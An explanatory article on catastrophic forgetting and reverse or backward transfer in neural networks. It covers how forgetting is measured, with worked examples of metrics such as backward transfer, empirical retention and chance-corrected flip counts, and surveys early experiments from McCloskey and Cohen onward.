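# Reverse transfer and catastrophic forgetting: how much of an earlier task survives fine-tuning on a later one

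## What reverse transfer and catastrophic forgetting are

Catastrophic forgetting is the large, rapid loss of a neural network's ability on one task when the network is later trained on another. It is common when tasks are trained one after the other, but part of the earlier ability may survive, and occasionally the later training improves it. Researchers measure the effect by testing the network again on the first task. Some call this retest "reverse transfer", while others use the term only for an improvement.

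The problem belongs to continual learning, the study of systems that learn from a changing stream of data. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) write in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that when new data arrive after a long training run, updating the network on the new data alone does not work. Continuing to train on old and new data together often gives disappointing results too, so companies tend to retrain the whole network from scratch at intervals, which is expensive.

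### Weights, gradient descent and fine-tuning

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it might turn the brightness of an image's pixels into scores for the digits 0 to 9. Layers of simple units connect the input to the output. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors, called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The network's weights hold what it has learned. An ordinary network doesn't have a separate set of weights for each ability, and the same weight may affect several.

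Training sets the weights. It needs a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. Gradient descent works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. For all the weights $\theta$ at once, a step on task A is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L_A(\theta)$$

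where $L_A$ is the loss on task A, $\nabla L_A$ is its gradient (the list of slopes, one for each weight) and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training repeats the step many times, on different examples.

Fine-tuning is the same procedure, except that it starts from trained weights instead of random ones and uses examples from a new task. The first task, A, is the source task, and the new one, B, is the target task. Each step follows $\nabla L_B$ and does not depend on $L_A$. Fine-tuning therefore does not favor a step that leaves task A intact over one that ruins it, if both lower the loss on B by the same amount.

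A model with two weights illustrates the consequence. Let its output be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Task A is to output 2 on the input (1, 1). If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises them equally until $w_1 = w_2 = 1$. Task B is to output 3 on the input (1, 0). Since the second input is zero, only $w_1$ affects the output, and fine-tuning on B raises $w_1$ from 1 to 3. On task A's input, the model now outputs 4 instead of 2.

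The model had enough capacity for both tasks. The weights $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -1$ solve both, and gradient descent on the two examples together would find them. Real networks behave the same way, as van de Ven and colleagues point out. A network that forgets A when it trains on A and then on B can learn both if training interleaves the examples, so a lack of capacity is not what causes the forgetting.

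Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, explain forgetting geometrically. A large network has many settings of its weights that do equally well on task A, and with so many weights to adjust, one that also works for a later task B probably lies close to the setting learned for A. But training on B minimizes only B's loss, so it can easily move the weights out of the region where the network still does well on A.

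In 1986, Hinton and colleagues speculated that the many small weight changes made for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. McCloskey and Cohen's 1989 experiments showed that they do not. The word "catastrophic" comes from the pair's remark that the networks forgot far more than people do.

### What a retest on the source task can find

Fine-tuning can also improve the two-weight model on task A. Suppose training on A stopped early, with both weights at 0.5, so the model outputs 1 where the right answer is 2. The right answer for task B is now 1.5 on the input (1, 0). Fine-tuning on B raises $w_1$ to 1.5, and the output on A becomes 2. This gain required that the model still had room to improve on A and that training on B moved the shared weight in the direction that reduced the error on A.

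So a retest has three possible results. The score on A may be higher than before fine-tuning. It may be lower but still above what it would be without any training on A, which is partial retention, or the ability may be gone.

Fine-tuning can erase a network's ability on an earlier task almost completely, or leave part of it intact. *Data Efficiency and Transfer Robustness in Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2025) reports a nearly total loss in Cellpose, a program that outlines cells in images. After a model trained on a broad collection of cell images was fine-tuned on a narrower one, its score on the original collection fell from 0.855 to 0.080, on a measure of overlap where 1 is perfect. Isele and Cosgun (2017) found partial retention in a network for a simulated car, in *Transferring Autonomous Driving Knowledge on Simulated and Real Intersections*. After fine-tuning on a second type of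 road intersection, their network did better on the first type than a network trained only on the second, but worse than one that had just been trained on the first.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found that further training often corrected language models' wrong answers in mathematics and logic. They add that such gains often reflect better use of knowledge the model already had.

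How much of the earlier task a network forgets depends heavily on how different the two tasks are. In one experiment in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024), a single parameter controlled this difference. Fine-tuning caused no forgetting at a value of 0.01, partial forgetting at 0.1, and total forgetting at 1 and 10. The same training procedure can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether networks forget, and it is hard to predict forgetting in one pair of tasks from a result on another without knowing how similar the tasks in each pair are.

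### Two meanings of "reverse transfer"

Reverse transfer first meant an improvement in the models of old tasks from learning a new one. Ruvolo and Eaton (2013) used the term in *ELLA*, a paper on an algorithm for learning many tasks in sequence. They complained that research on transfer learning used old tasks to help with a new one but did not consider whether the new one could improve the models of the old. Gaunt, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2016) adopted the term in the same sense in *Differentiable Programs with Neural Libraries*, citing Ruvolo and Eaton. *Forward and Backward Knowledge Transfer for Sentiment Classification* (2019), a paper on classifying opinions in text, uses "backward" in its title and "reverse knowledge transfer" in its body.

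Isele, Cosgun and Fujimura (2017) also use the term in a second sense in *Analyzing Knowledge Transfer in Deep Q-Networks for Autonomously Handling Multiple Intersections*. They repeat the older definition, an improvement on an earlier task. But when they list what they investigate, reverse transfer refers to whether a network trained on A and then on B preserves its knowledge of A. Under the same heading, they report that scores on the source task dropped. Isele had published with Eaton the year before, which may be how the term reached the driving experiments.

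With both meanings in play, "the network was tested for reverse transfer" and "the network showed reverse transfer" are easy to confuse, and the first may describe a heavy loss. Separate names remove the difficulty. A *reverse-transfer test* is the retest on the source task, whatever it finds. *Positive reverse transfer* is an improvement on the source task caused by training on the target task. (The Cellpose study uses the words for something else again, namely training on the same two image collections in the opposite order.)

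Most work on continual learning uses the term "backward transfer". Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, define it as how learning a task affects performance on an earlier one. It can be positive or negative, and a large negative value is catastrophic forgetting. On this definition, a reverse-transfer test measures backward transfer, and positive reverse transfer is backward transfer above zero.

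Some researchers use "backward transfer" only for improvements. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023) describes it as the use of new expertise to improve on a known task. Harmon and colleagues also reserve the term for gains. They compare answers question by question, counting a change from wrong to right as backward transfer and a change from right to wrong as forgetting. A model can show a lot of both, but Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's measure would show only the net change. A report of "no backward transfer" may therefore mean that performance stayed the same, or that nothing improved and a great deal was lost.

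### How ELLA lets later tasks improve earlier ones

ELLA, Ruvolo and Eaton's algorithm, remains a clear case of positive reverse transfer, and its design explains why the gains occur. It does not train a deep neural network. The model for each task $t$ is a linear or logistic regression, which a single list of numbers $\theta^{(t)}$ describes completely. ELLA builds this list from parts:

$$\theta^{(t)} = L\,s^{(t)}$$

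Here $L$ is a library of components that all tasks share, and $s^{(t)}$ is a vector of how much task $t$ uses each component. Most entries in $s^{(t)}$ are zero.

When a new task arrives, ELLA first fits a model to that task's data alone. It also records how quickly the loss rises as the model's parameters move away from this fit, which shows which parameters matter most. It then holds the library fixed and looks for the recipe that comes closest to the separate fit. Finally, it holds the recipes fixed and recalculates the library to keep the combinations as close as possible to the separate fits for all tasks so far.

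ELLA updates the recipe for an old task only when more data for that task arrive. The old task can still benefit from later learning, because its model is the product of the recipe and the library, so improving the library improves the model. Ruvolo and Eaton remark that leaving the recipe unchanged seems at first to rule out this benefit.

The ELLA algorithm was tested on 100 artificial regression problems, land mine detection in 29 regions, 21 tasks of recognising facial movements, and exam score prediction in 139 London schools. In all four data sets, accuracy on a task reliably rose between the time ELLA first learned it and the end of the whole sequence. The gain was largest for early tasks, which ELLA learned when it had seen little data and its library was still crude. With few exceptions, later learning did not harm the early models. The experiments used 100 random task orders, so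 the larger gain for early tasks cannot come from a lucky choice of first tasks. However, the plots show fitted trend lines, so the result describes the general tendency and does not mean that every task gained.

None of this applies to a single network fine-tuned on a second task. Such a network has no recipe for task A that stays fixed while it trains on B, because typically all its weights are shared and can change. ELLA also protects earlier tasks by using stored summaries of all of them each time it recalculates the library, whereas ordinary fine-tuning uses only the loss on B.

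The second safeguard may well matter more than the first. Gaunt and colleagues trained a system on eight tasks with small grids of handwritten digits or arithmetic signs. All tasks shared two image-reading networks, and each had its own short learned program. Accuracy on the first task, adding the digits in the top row, kept rising after its examples stopped, because later tasks improved the shared digit reader. It ended at 87%. A comparison network also had a shared image reader and separate layers for each task, but it ended at 24% on the first task. Its scores on the digit tasks fell whenever training switched to the arithmetic signs. Separate layers did not help much when later training could damage the shared reader. Gaunt and colleagues suspect that their system avoided this because a program either uses an image reader for its proper purpose or doesn't call it, which leaves the reader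 unchanged.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato improved accuracy on earlier tasks in a single network with no parts reserved for individual tasks. Their method stores some examples of each old task and alters any update that would raise the loss on them. Over 20 tasks of reading digits rotated by different angles, accuracy on earlier tasks rose by an average of 5 percentage points after one pass through each task's data. The same network without the stored examples lost 8 points. With five passes per task, the network lost 2 points with the stored examples and 40 without them. The result seems to depend on whether updates take the old tasks into account. Even when they do, the gains are modest, and van de Ven and colleagues list positive backward transfer among the things that have been especially hard to achieve with neural networks.

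### Stability and plasticity

Storing a separate set of weights for every task also rules out forgetting, but then later training cannot improve performance on earlier tasks. In the experiments of *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), only the two methods that kept updating old weights could in principle have improved on earlier tasks, but both forgot a good deal and showed no gains.

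This is one form of the stability-plasticity dilemma. A network needs plasticity to learn new things and stability to keep what it has learned. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013) describes constant forgetting when there is too much plasticity, and early learning so entrenched that little new is learned when there is too much stability. Kirkpatrick and colleagues produced both failures in one experiment on digit images with shuffled pixels. Plain fine-tuning made the network forget the first task. When they tied every weight equally to its old value, the network forgot much less but could not learn the second task properly. Their remedy, elastic weight consolidation, ties each weight to its old value according to its importance for the old task, and it let the network learn both. Many methods have followed, but *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning*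 (2026) still describes a trade-off in which naively improving one side worsens the other, and *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts learning without forgetting among the field's major unsolved problems.

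## How the survival of an earlier task is measured

Every measure of how much survives fine-tuning compares the fine-tuned network's score on the source task with a baseline, such as the same network's score before fine-tuning or the score of a network that never trained on the source task. Depending on the baseline, the same network can be reported as showing heavy forgetting or substantial retention. Suppose a fine-tuned network gets 85% on its source task. If it got 99% before fine-tuning, it has lost 14 points. If a network trained only on the target task gets 74% on the same test, the fine-tuned network still has an 11-point advantage from its earlier training.

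### Backward transfer and the table of scores

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato start from a table. Each time a network finishes one of the $T$ tasks in a sequence, they test it on all of them. The entry $R_{i,j}$ is its accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$, so each column follows one task through the whole sequence. The entry $R_{j,j}$ is the score on a task just after the network learned it, and $R_{T,j}$ is the score on that task at the end. Backward transfer is the average difference between them:

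$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}\right)$$

With only two tasks there is a single term, the source-task score after fine-tuning minus the score before. In the example above it is −14 points. Many studies subtract the other way round, so that a positive number means a drop in score, as in *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning*.

With more tasks, the average can hide gains and losses on individual tasks. A gain of 10 points on one old task and a loss of 10 on another give a backward transfer of zero. *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting* (2018) proposes two scores, "remembering" for losses and "positive backward transfer" for gains. But it averages over the tasks before separating losses from gains, so the two changes in this example would still cancel, and the network would get a perfect score for remembering.

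### Other baselines from the same table

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, subtract from the best score the network ever had on the task instead of its score just after learning it. In the notation above, their forgetting measure for task $j$ after training on task $k$ is

$$f_j^k = \max_{l<k} R_{l,j} - R_{k,j}$$

In one example, a network learns four tasks in turn and scores 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 on the first task after learning each one. Backward transfer records a loss of 0.2, from the initial 0.7 to the final 0.5. The forgetting measure gives 0.3 because it counts the drop from the peak of 0.8, reached after the second task. The measure in *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting* averages the change over every stage after the first, and would give a loss of about 0.07 for this task.

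The choice of measure depends on the question. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026), a paper on language models that store their experience in an external memory, describes backward transfer as the net effect of later learning and forgetting as the fall from the best performance so far. Scores vary by chance from one test to the next, and the highest of many scores is likely to be a lucky one, so frequent testing tends to make forgetting look larger when it is measured from the peak. With only two tasks and one test after each, the two measures differ only in sign.

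Some researchers divide the drop in score by the earlier score. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) reports this relative forgetting alongside absolute measures, to account for tasks with different scales. In the four-task example, it would be 0.2 divided by 0.7, or 29%. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) define backward transfer this way in *LifeMem*, so their percentages are not comparable with Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's points. A rise from 10% to 12% correct is a gain of 2 points by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's definition and 20% by *LifeMem*'s.

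Dividing by the whole earlier score also assumes that a network that has completely forgotten the task would score zero, but an untrained network may score much higher. For some of its scores, *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) divides instead by the improvement that training on the task originally brought, which is more informative. If training raised accuracy from 50% to 70% and it later fell to 60%, half of the improvement is gone. For perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text, the paper takes the logarithm and records only increases. A model that got better at the old text therefore gets a forgetting score of zero, the same as one that did not change.

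A small loss in performance can also mean that the network never learned the earlier task well. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) calls this a floor effect and warns that it makes backward transfer misleading in reinforcement learning, where networks often fail to learn a task at all. It proposes reporting the fraction of tasks the network learned to a set standard and calculating a normalized loss for only those tasks.

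Too much stability can also produce a good retention score, because a network that learns nothing new forgets nothing. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore pair forgetting with "intransigence", the inability to learn a new task:

$$I_k = a_k^* - R_{k,k}$$

Here $a_k^*$ is the accuracy on task $k$ of a reference network trained on the data for all tasks up to $k$ at once. A retention figure is hard to interpret without some measure of how well the network learned the target task.

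### Empirical retention

All the measures so far track one network over time, so they show how far its score fell but not how much of the remaining score comes from training on the source task. In their paper on the driving experiments, Isele and colleagues explain why retention is difficult to define.

One difficulty is that training on the target task also teaches part of the source task. A network that has learned when to cross six lanes of traffic has learned something about safe gaps between cars, which is useful for a right turn but should not count as a memory of right turns. The other difficulty is that a network may retain knowledge that its score does not reflect. It might fail the source task completely but still have weights that could let it relearn the task quickly.

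Their working definition deals with the first difficulty. It takes the fine-tuned network's score on the source task and subtracts the score of a direct copy, meaning a network trained only on the target task and tested on the source task without any change:

$$\text{empirical retention} = S_{A \to B} - S_B$$

Both scores are for task A. $S_{A \to B}$ belongs to the network trained on A and then on B, and $S_B$ to the network trained on B alone. Writing $S_A$ for the score of a network trained only on A, the familiar loss is $S_A - S_{A \to B}$. The loss and the empirical retention add up to the gap $S_A - S_B$, which is everything that training on A could have added. Dividing the retention by this gap gives the share that survived:

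$$\text{surviving share} = \frac{S_{A \to B} - S_B}{S_A - S_B}$$

In these experiments, a network trained on right turns succeeded in 99.0% of right turns, and a network trained only on the six-lane crossing succeeded in 74.1% of them. Suppose a network trained on right turns and then on the crossing succeeds in 85% of right turns. Its forgetting is 99.0 − 85 = 14.0 points, and its empirical retention is 85 − 74.1 = 10.9 points. The first two networks differ by 24.9 points, so about 44% of the advantage from training on right turns survived. Using zero as the floor instead of 74.1% would give 85 / 99, or about 86%.

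In the next table, the hypothetical score stays at 85% and only the target task changes. Isele and colleagues measured the scores of the target-only networks.

| Target task | Target-only network on right turns | Forgetting | Empirical retention | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-lane crossing | 74.1% | 14.0 points | 10.9 points | 44% |
| Left turn across two lanes | 81.1% | 14.0 points | 3.9 points | 22% |
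| Left turn | 98.5% | 14.0 points | −13.5 points | not meaningful |

Forgetting is the same in every row. After fine-tuning on the ordinary left turn, however, a score of 85% would be strange, because a network never trained on right turns scores 98.5%. The surviving share is useless in this case because the gap is only half a point. A fine-tuned network would have kept 20% of the gap if it scored 98.6% and 80% if it scored 98.9%, and that 0.3-point difference in score could easily be noise.

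The baselines also have to match in the amount of training. The network that scored 99.0% had 25,000 training iterations on right turns, whereas the networks that Isele and colleagues fine-tuned had 10,000 on their source task. A loss measured from 99.0% could therefore include skill that the fine-tuned network never had. Forgetting should be measured from that network's own score just before fine-tuning. The baseline for retention is better matched, because the target-only networks and the fine-tuned ones both had 25,000 iterations on the target task.

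Empirical retention may still overstate how much of the source task survives fine-tuning. The target-only network starts from random weights, while the fine-tuned network starts from weights trained on a related task. Isele and colleagues found that starting from trained weights usually improved performance on the target task. If learning the target task better also improves performance on the source task, part of the measured retention is new learning that the earlier training made easier.

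Having both baselines is still useful because it lets Isele and Cosgun report forgetting and partial retention in the same networks. For a large language model, the target-only baseline is seldom practical because it would mean training a model from scratch on the fine-tuning data alone, and such a model might barely be able to process the questions. Harmon and colleagues instead compare each model with the version from which its further training started. That comparison can show a loss or a gain, but not how much of the final score came from the later training.

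### Counting individual answers

Harmon and colleagues also object to averaging over the questions in a test. Knowing one US president, they point out, does not make up for forgetting another. Their measures therefore count flips in single answers. If $F$ is the fraction of questions that go from correct to wrong and $BT$ the fraction that go from wrong to correct, the change in average accuracy $\bar a$ is

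$$\bar a^{\text{post}} - \bar a^{\text{pre}} = BT - F$$

If accuracy on the earlier task falls from 80% to 70%, the model may have lost correct answers to 10% of the questions and gained none, or lost 25% and gained 15%. Accuracy is the same in both cases, but a user who relied on the lost answers would notice the difference.

Counting flips has its own problem on multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses will change some answers at random. Two models that toss a coin on every yes-or-no question will show 25% forgetting, though neither knew anything. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the $k$ options. Wrong answers are then failed guesses. For every $k-1$ failed guesses there should be one lucky one, so the fraction of questions that the model gets right by luck is $(1-\bar a)/(k-1)$. They multiply this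 fraction, before training, by the error rate after training:

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,\left(1-\bar a^{\text{post}}\right)$$

The adjusted forgetting is $F - F_{\text{chance}}$, or zero if that difference is negative. The correction for backward transfer works the same way.

For example, a model's accuracy on four-option questions might fall from 80% to 70%. Lucky guesses before training make up 0.20 / 3, or 6.7%, of the questions. Multiplying this by the later error rate of 0.30 gives a chance term of 2 points. If no answers went from wrong to correct, raw forgetting is 10 points and adjusted forgetting is 8. Harmon and colleagues use the same numbers as an illustration but give the adjusted figure as "about 6%", which does not follow from their formula. The figure appears in both their 2025 preprint and the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning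 conference.

The formula can remove too little of the apparent forgetting that guessing causes. Consider a model that scores 80% on four-option questions both before and after training, with the same knowledge each time. On the assumption above, it knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses on the other 26.7%. A quarter of those guesses are right the first time. If the model guesses afresh after training, three quarters of these become wrong, which is 5% of all questions. The formula removes only 1.3 points, because it applies the error rate for the whole test (20%) to questions on which the model is guessing and is wrong 75% of the time. The remaining 3.7 points would look like forgetting. Real models may well repeat their old guesses, which would produce fewer random flips, so the size of the error in practice is uncertain.

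Harmon and colleagues also checked the correction by running the tests with several random seeds, which change the random choices a model makes as it writes. They calculated forgetting only from questions where two runs agreed both before and after training. The results correlated strongly with the adjusted measure. This correlation supports comparisons between models and subjects more than the exact level of forgetting, especially when that level is low.

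They also calculate a ceiling, because a model cannot forget what it did not know. The most it can forget is its accuracy before training with the lucky guesses taken out:

$$F_{\max} = \frac{k\,\bar a^{\text{pre}} - 1}{k-1}$$

If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 80% on four-option questions implies that it knows 73.3% of the answers. A later score of 70% implies that it knows 60%, so its knowledge fell by 13.3 points while its score fell by only 10. Guessing can create the appearance of forgetting, but it can also hide real forgetting, because the model still gets about a quarter of the forgotten questions right by luck.

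None of these corrections helps if the scoring program misreads the answer. A lower score may mean only that the model no longer answers in the form the test expects. Harmon and colleagues found that models specialised for programming sometimes put a correct answer inside a piece of code, where a program looking for a letter such as "B" missed it. Forgetting in such models also looked much larger when the question came without worked examples of the expected format. They therefore gave models without instruction training a few examples first, and used a second language model to check that the results were not caused by how answers were extracted.

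### When the output layer changes

An image classifier's last layer has one output for each possible label, so a network trained to recognise ten digits needs different outputs to recognise bird species. A common way to fine-tune it is to replace the output layer with a new one. The network can then no longer be tested on classifying digits, even if its remaining layers retain much of what it learned about them.

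One solution is to keep a separate output layer for each task and reattach the right one for the test. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato did this on CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, which they divided into 20 tasks. Another is to use a single layer with an output for every label so far. Chaudhry and colleagues call the first arrangement multi-head and the second single-head, and illustrate the difference with a network that learns digits in pairs, starting with 0 and 1, then 2 and 3. In a multi-head test, the network is given the pair the image comes from, so it chooses between two labels and would get 50% by guessing. In a single-head test, it chooses among all ten digits and would get 10% by guessing. Chaudhry and colleagues prefer the single-head test as more realistic, because outside the laboratory the network isn't given the task an image belongs to.

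The choice of test changes the measured forgetting even when the weights are identical. A network might still separate 0 from 1 perfectly but call both of them 8 or 9, the labels it saw last. It would show no forgetting in the multi-head test and total forgetting in the single-head test, which allows all labels. *Memory-Efficient Semi-Supervised Continual Learning* (2021) reports both kinds of result and notes that the single-head test gets harder as labels accumulate, so some of the fall in score comes from the added difficulty.

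Reattaching the old output layer can also bias the measurement. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) gives the example of a network whose features in the last internal layer stay the same but change order. The old output layer's weights still match the original order, so its answers become useless and the standard measures show total forgetting, although the features still contain all the information.

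### Probes and savings

A probe gets around the old output layer. The experimenter freezes the fine-tuned network, feeds it examples from the source task, and trains a small new classifier on its internal activations, the numbers that its units produce. The classifier's accuracy on fresh examples shows how easily it can read the source-task answers from those activations. The same paper defines representation forgetting as the fall in this accuracy:

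$$\text{Acc}(W_a, f_a) - \text{Acc}(W_b, f_b)$$

Here $f_a$ is the network before the later training and $f_b$ is the network after it. The best linear classifiers for each are $W_a$ and $W_b$, and both accuracies are for the source task. By this measure, ordinary fine-tuning often did much less damage than the test scores suggested.

But a probe trains on source-task data, so the probe itself learns some of the task. It may also do well on a network that never trained on the source task, if the target task taught that network similar features. High probe accuracy after fine-tuning is therefore evidence of survival only to the extent that it exceeds the accuracy of the same kind of probe on a direct copy, a network trained on the target task alone. Nor does high accuracy mean that the network can still do the task by itself, since someone first has to supply the examples and train the classifier.

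Savings address the other difficulty that Isele and colleagues raised, a weight configuration that allows quick relearning. The experimenter trains the fine-tuned network on the source task again and counts the steps it needs to reach a fixed score:

$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{relearn}}}{N_{\text{first}}}$$

If the task took 10,000 steps to learn the first time and 2,000 the second, savings are 80%, even if the network's score had dropped to chance in between. Like the other measures, savings depend on the baseline, because training on the target task may make the source task easier to learn even for a network that has never seen the source task. To isolate what remains of the first training, $N_{\text{first}}$ should come from a network that trained on the target task before learning the source task for the first time.

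Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, argue for separating forgetting from performance, because a system can perform well with outdated beliefs or lose relevant knowledge without any immediate change in its score. They define forgetting through the consistency of a system's predictions from one update to the next, and try to exclude changes that new data justify. In a small classifier, their measure rose sharply when the task changed. The measure describes how strongly a learning process tends to lose information at a given time, so it can be used to compare very different kinds of learning. Finding how much of a particular source task remains after fine-tuning still requires a test on that task and a suitable baseline.

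## Early experiments on small networks, 1989 to 2013

Cognitive scientists ran the first experiments on catastrophic forgetting to find out whether neural networks could serve as models of human memory. They called such networks "connectionist" and the forgetting "catastrophic interference". Their networks were tiny by present standards, and much of the detail is now mainly of historical interest, but the central result has held up. Van de Ven and colleagues still describe the same tendency to forget in deep networks, and one remedy from these years, mixing old data into new training, is still used under the name replay.

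### Addition facts in two blocks

McCloskey and Cohen taught a network simple arithmetic. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, describe its design. The network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units (those between input and output) and 24 output units. Twelve input units represented the first digit of a problem, twelve represented the second, and four represented the operation. Each digit switched on three adjacent units out of its twelve, and consecutive digits shared two of those three. The problems 1 + 3 and 2 + 3 therefore shared six of their seven active input units, although their answers differ.

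The network learned addition easily when training mixed all the problems together. McCloskey and Cohen then split the problems into blocks, reasoning that children learn them this way. The source task was the 17 "ones" problems, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. The network trained on these until every output unit was within 0.1 of its target, which took about 35 passes. It then trained only on the 17 "twos" problems, while they kept retesting it on the ones.

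Hetherington and Seidenberg rebuilt the network and averaged their results over several runs. The table gives the share of ones problems that each network still answered correctly. The later figures for the original experiment come from French's 1999 review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*.

| Passes through the twos | McCloskey and Cohen | Hetherington and Seidenberg |
|---|---|---|
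| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 57% | 54% |
| 2 | 30% | not given |
| 5 | 20% | 18% |
| 10 | 1% | not given |
| 15 | 0% | not given |
| 40 | not given | 12.5% |

The problems 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 were in both of McCloskey and Cohen's sets. The score of zero presumably excludes them, since a network that has learned the twos should get them right. Hetherington and Seidenberg put each of these two problems in only one set. Their network still answered 2 of 16 ones problems correctly after 40 passes, but this is weak evidence of retention because a network trained only on the twos might do as well by luck.

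The experiment is much stronger evidence about cause because the same network could learn all the problems when they were mixed during training, so the order of training must explain the loss. McCloskey and Cohen also tried adding hidden units, changing the learning rate, training longer on the first block and freezing some of the weights. None of these changes helped enough, although elastic weight consolidation later had more success by limiting changes to some weights more than others, instead of freezing them.

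Hetherington and Seidenberg accepted the result but doubted how widely it generalized. They attributed the forgetting to the rigid training scheme, which they thought was little like how children learn. They also found that the network relearned the addition problems involving one faster than it learned new problems.

### Word lists, in people and in a network

McCloskey and Cohen's second experiment allowed a direct comparison with people because it copied a 1959 study by Barnes and Underwood, which McLaren (1993) describes in *APECS*. Volunteers learned eight pairs, each a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", until they got all eight right. They then learned a second list with the same syllables and new adjectives, so "dax" might now go with "keen". Once they had passed 90% on the second list, they could still recall about half of the first. Control groups suggested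 that the passage of time alone did not explain the decline.

The network received a syllable on one group of input units and a pattern identifying the first or second list on another, and had to produce the adjective paired with that syllable on that list. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why there are complementary learning systems in the hippocampus and neocortex*, compared the network's forgetting with people's. People forgot the first list gradually and kept about half of it, while the network lost practically all of it before getting a single answer on the second list right. When training alternated between the lists, the network reached 100% on both.

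McLaren reproduced the loss with two pairs per list and examined the weights to find out why it happened. After training on the first list, the unit for "dax" strongly activated "regal", whichever list the input specified. To answer "keen" on the second list, the network had to suppress "regal", and it then no longer gave the old answer for the first list. The first list would have survived if "regal" had depended on a hidden unit that became active only when "dax" and the first list appeared together. The first round of training did not favor this solution because it never included the second list's pattern. McLaren changed the learning rule so that a hidden unit came to represent each pair and its output weights changed little during later training, which allowed the network to retain both lists.

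Word lists of this kind are close to a worst case, since every old question is repeated with a different answer and only the list pattern distinguishes the two. People did far better with the same material, but that comparison does not show that a network would lose as much when the second task merely differs from the first.

### Recognizing what has been seen before

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, tested whether networks could tell studied items from new ones. The networks were encoders, which learn to reproduce their input as their output. If the output closely matches the input, the network has presumably seen the item before. Ratcliff presented the items one after another, as in memory experiments with people, and found two problems.

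The first problem was rapid forgetting. Even one round of training on new material damaged the network's memory of well-learned items, and adding hidden units did not help. The network retained items it had learned as a group better than items it had learned one at a time, but its memory of the grouped items still declined greatly.

The second problem was that more learning did not reliably make the networks better at distinguishing old items from new ones. In some cases they became steadily worse, whereas people improve. French's review describes a related failure that Sharkey and Sharkey analysed in 1995 and called "catastrophic remembering". An encoder that has learned enough patterns may learn to copy any input. It then reproduces old and new items equally well, so its outputs no longer show which items it was trained on. This network would get a perfect memory score on a retest of the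 old items alone, so the test also needs unseen items as a baseline.

### Overlapping representations

By the early 1990s, researchers usually attributed catastrophic forgetting to overlap between a network's internal representations. A network represents each input as a pattern of activity across its hidden units, and in a distributed representation many units take part in each pattern. French (1991) argued in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* that forgetting is a direct consequence of overlap between these patterns. A look-up table avoids this kind of forgetting because it stores each item in its own place, but it cannot generalise.

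The arithmetic of gradient descent shows why overlap matters. Let $a_j^{\text{new}}$ be the activity of hidden unit $j$ on a new item and $\delta_i$ the correction that output unit $i$ needs. A training step changes the weight from $j$ to $i$ by $\eta\,\delta_i\,a_j^{\text{new}}$. If an old item produces activities $a_j^{\text{old}}$, the total input to output unit $i$ on the old item shifts by

$$\eta\,\delta_i \sum_j a_j^{\text{new}}\,a_j^{\text{old}}$$

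If no hidden unit is active for both items, the sum is zero and the step leaves the old answer alone. The more activity the two patterns share, the further the old answer moves. (The formula leaves out the weights between input and hidden units, which also change and can alter the old item's pattern itself.)

French measured overlap slightly differently, by taking the smaller of the two activities at each hidden unit and averaging the results. For the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the overlap is (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4, or 0.3. To reduce overlap, French added a training step called activation sharpening, which raises the activity of the one or two most active hidden units, lowers that of the rest, and adjusts the incoming weights to match. At the strength French used, an activity of 0.6 in one of the most active units rises to 0.68, and an activity of 0.4 in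 any other unit falls to 0.32.

The test used a network with eight input, eight hidden and eight output units. It learned eleven associations and then a twelfth, and French counted the training cycles it needed to relearn one of the original eleven. With ordinary training, relearning took 330 cycles on average over twenty runs. Sharpening one unit cut the average to 81, and sharpening two cut it to 53. With three it rose to 175, and with four or five there was no advantage over ordinary training. Overlap followed much the same pattern. French stopped every run at 500 cycles, so the averages may understate how long the slowest networks would have taken. The experiment also measured only how fast the network relearned an old item, and the network did very badly on that item when it first saw it again.

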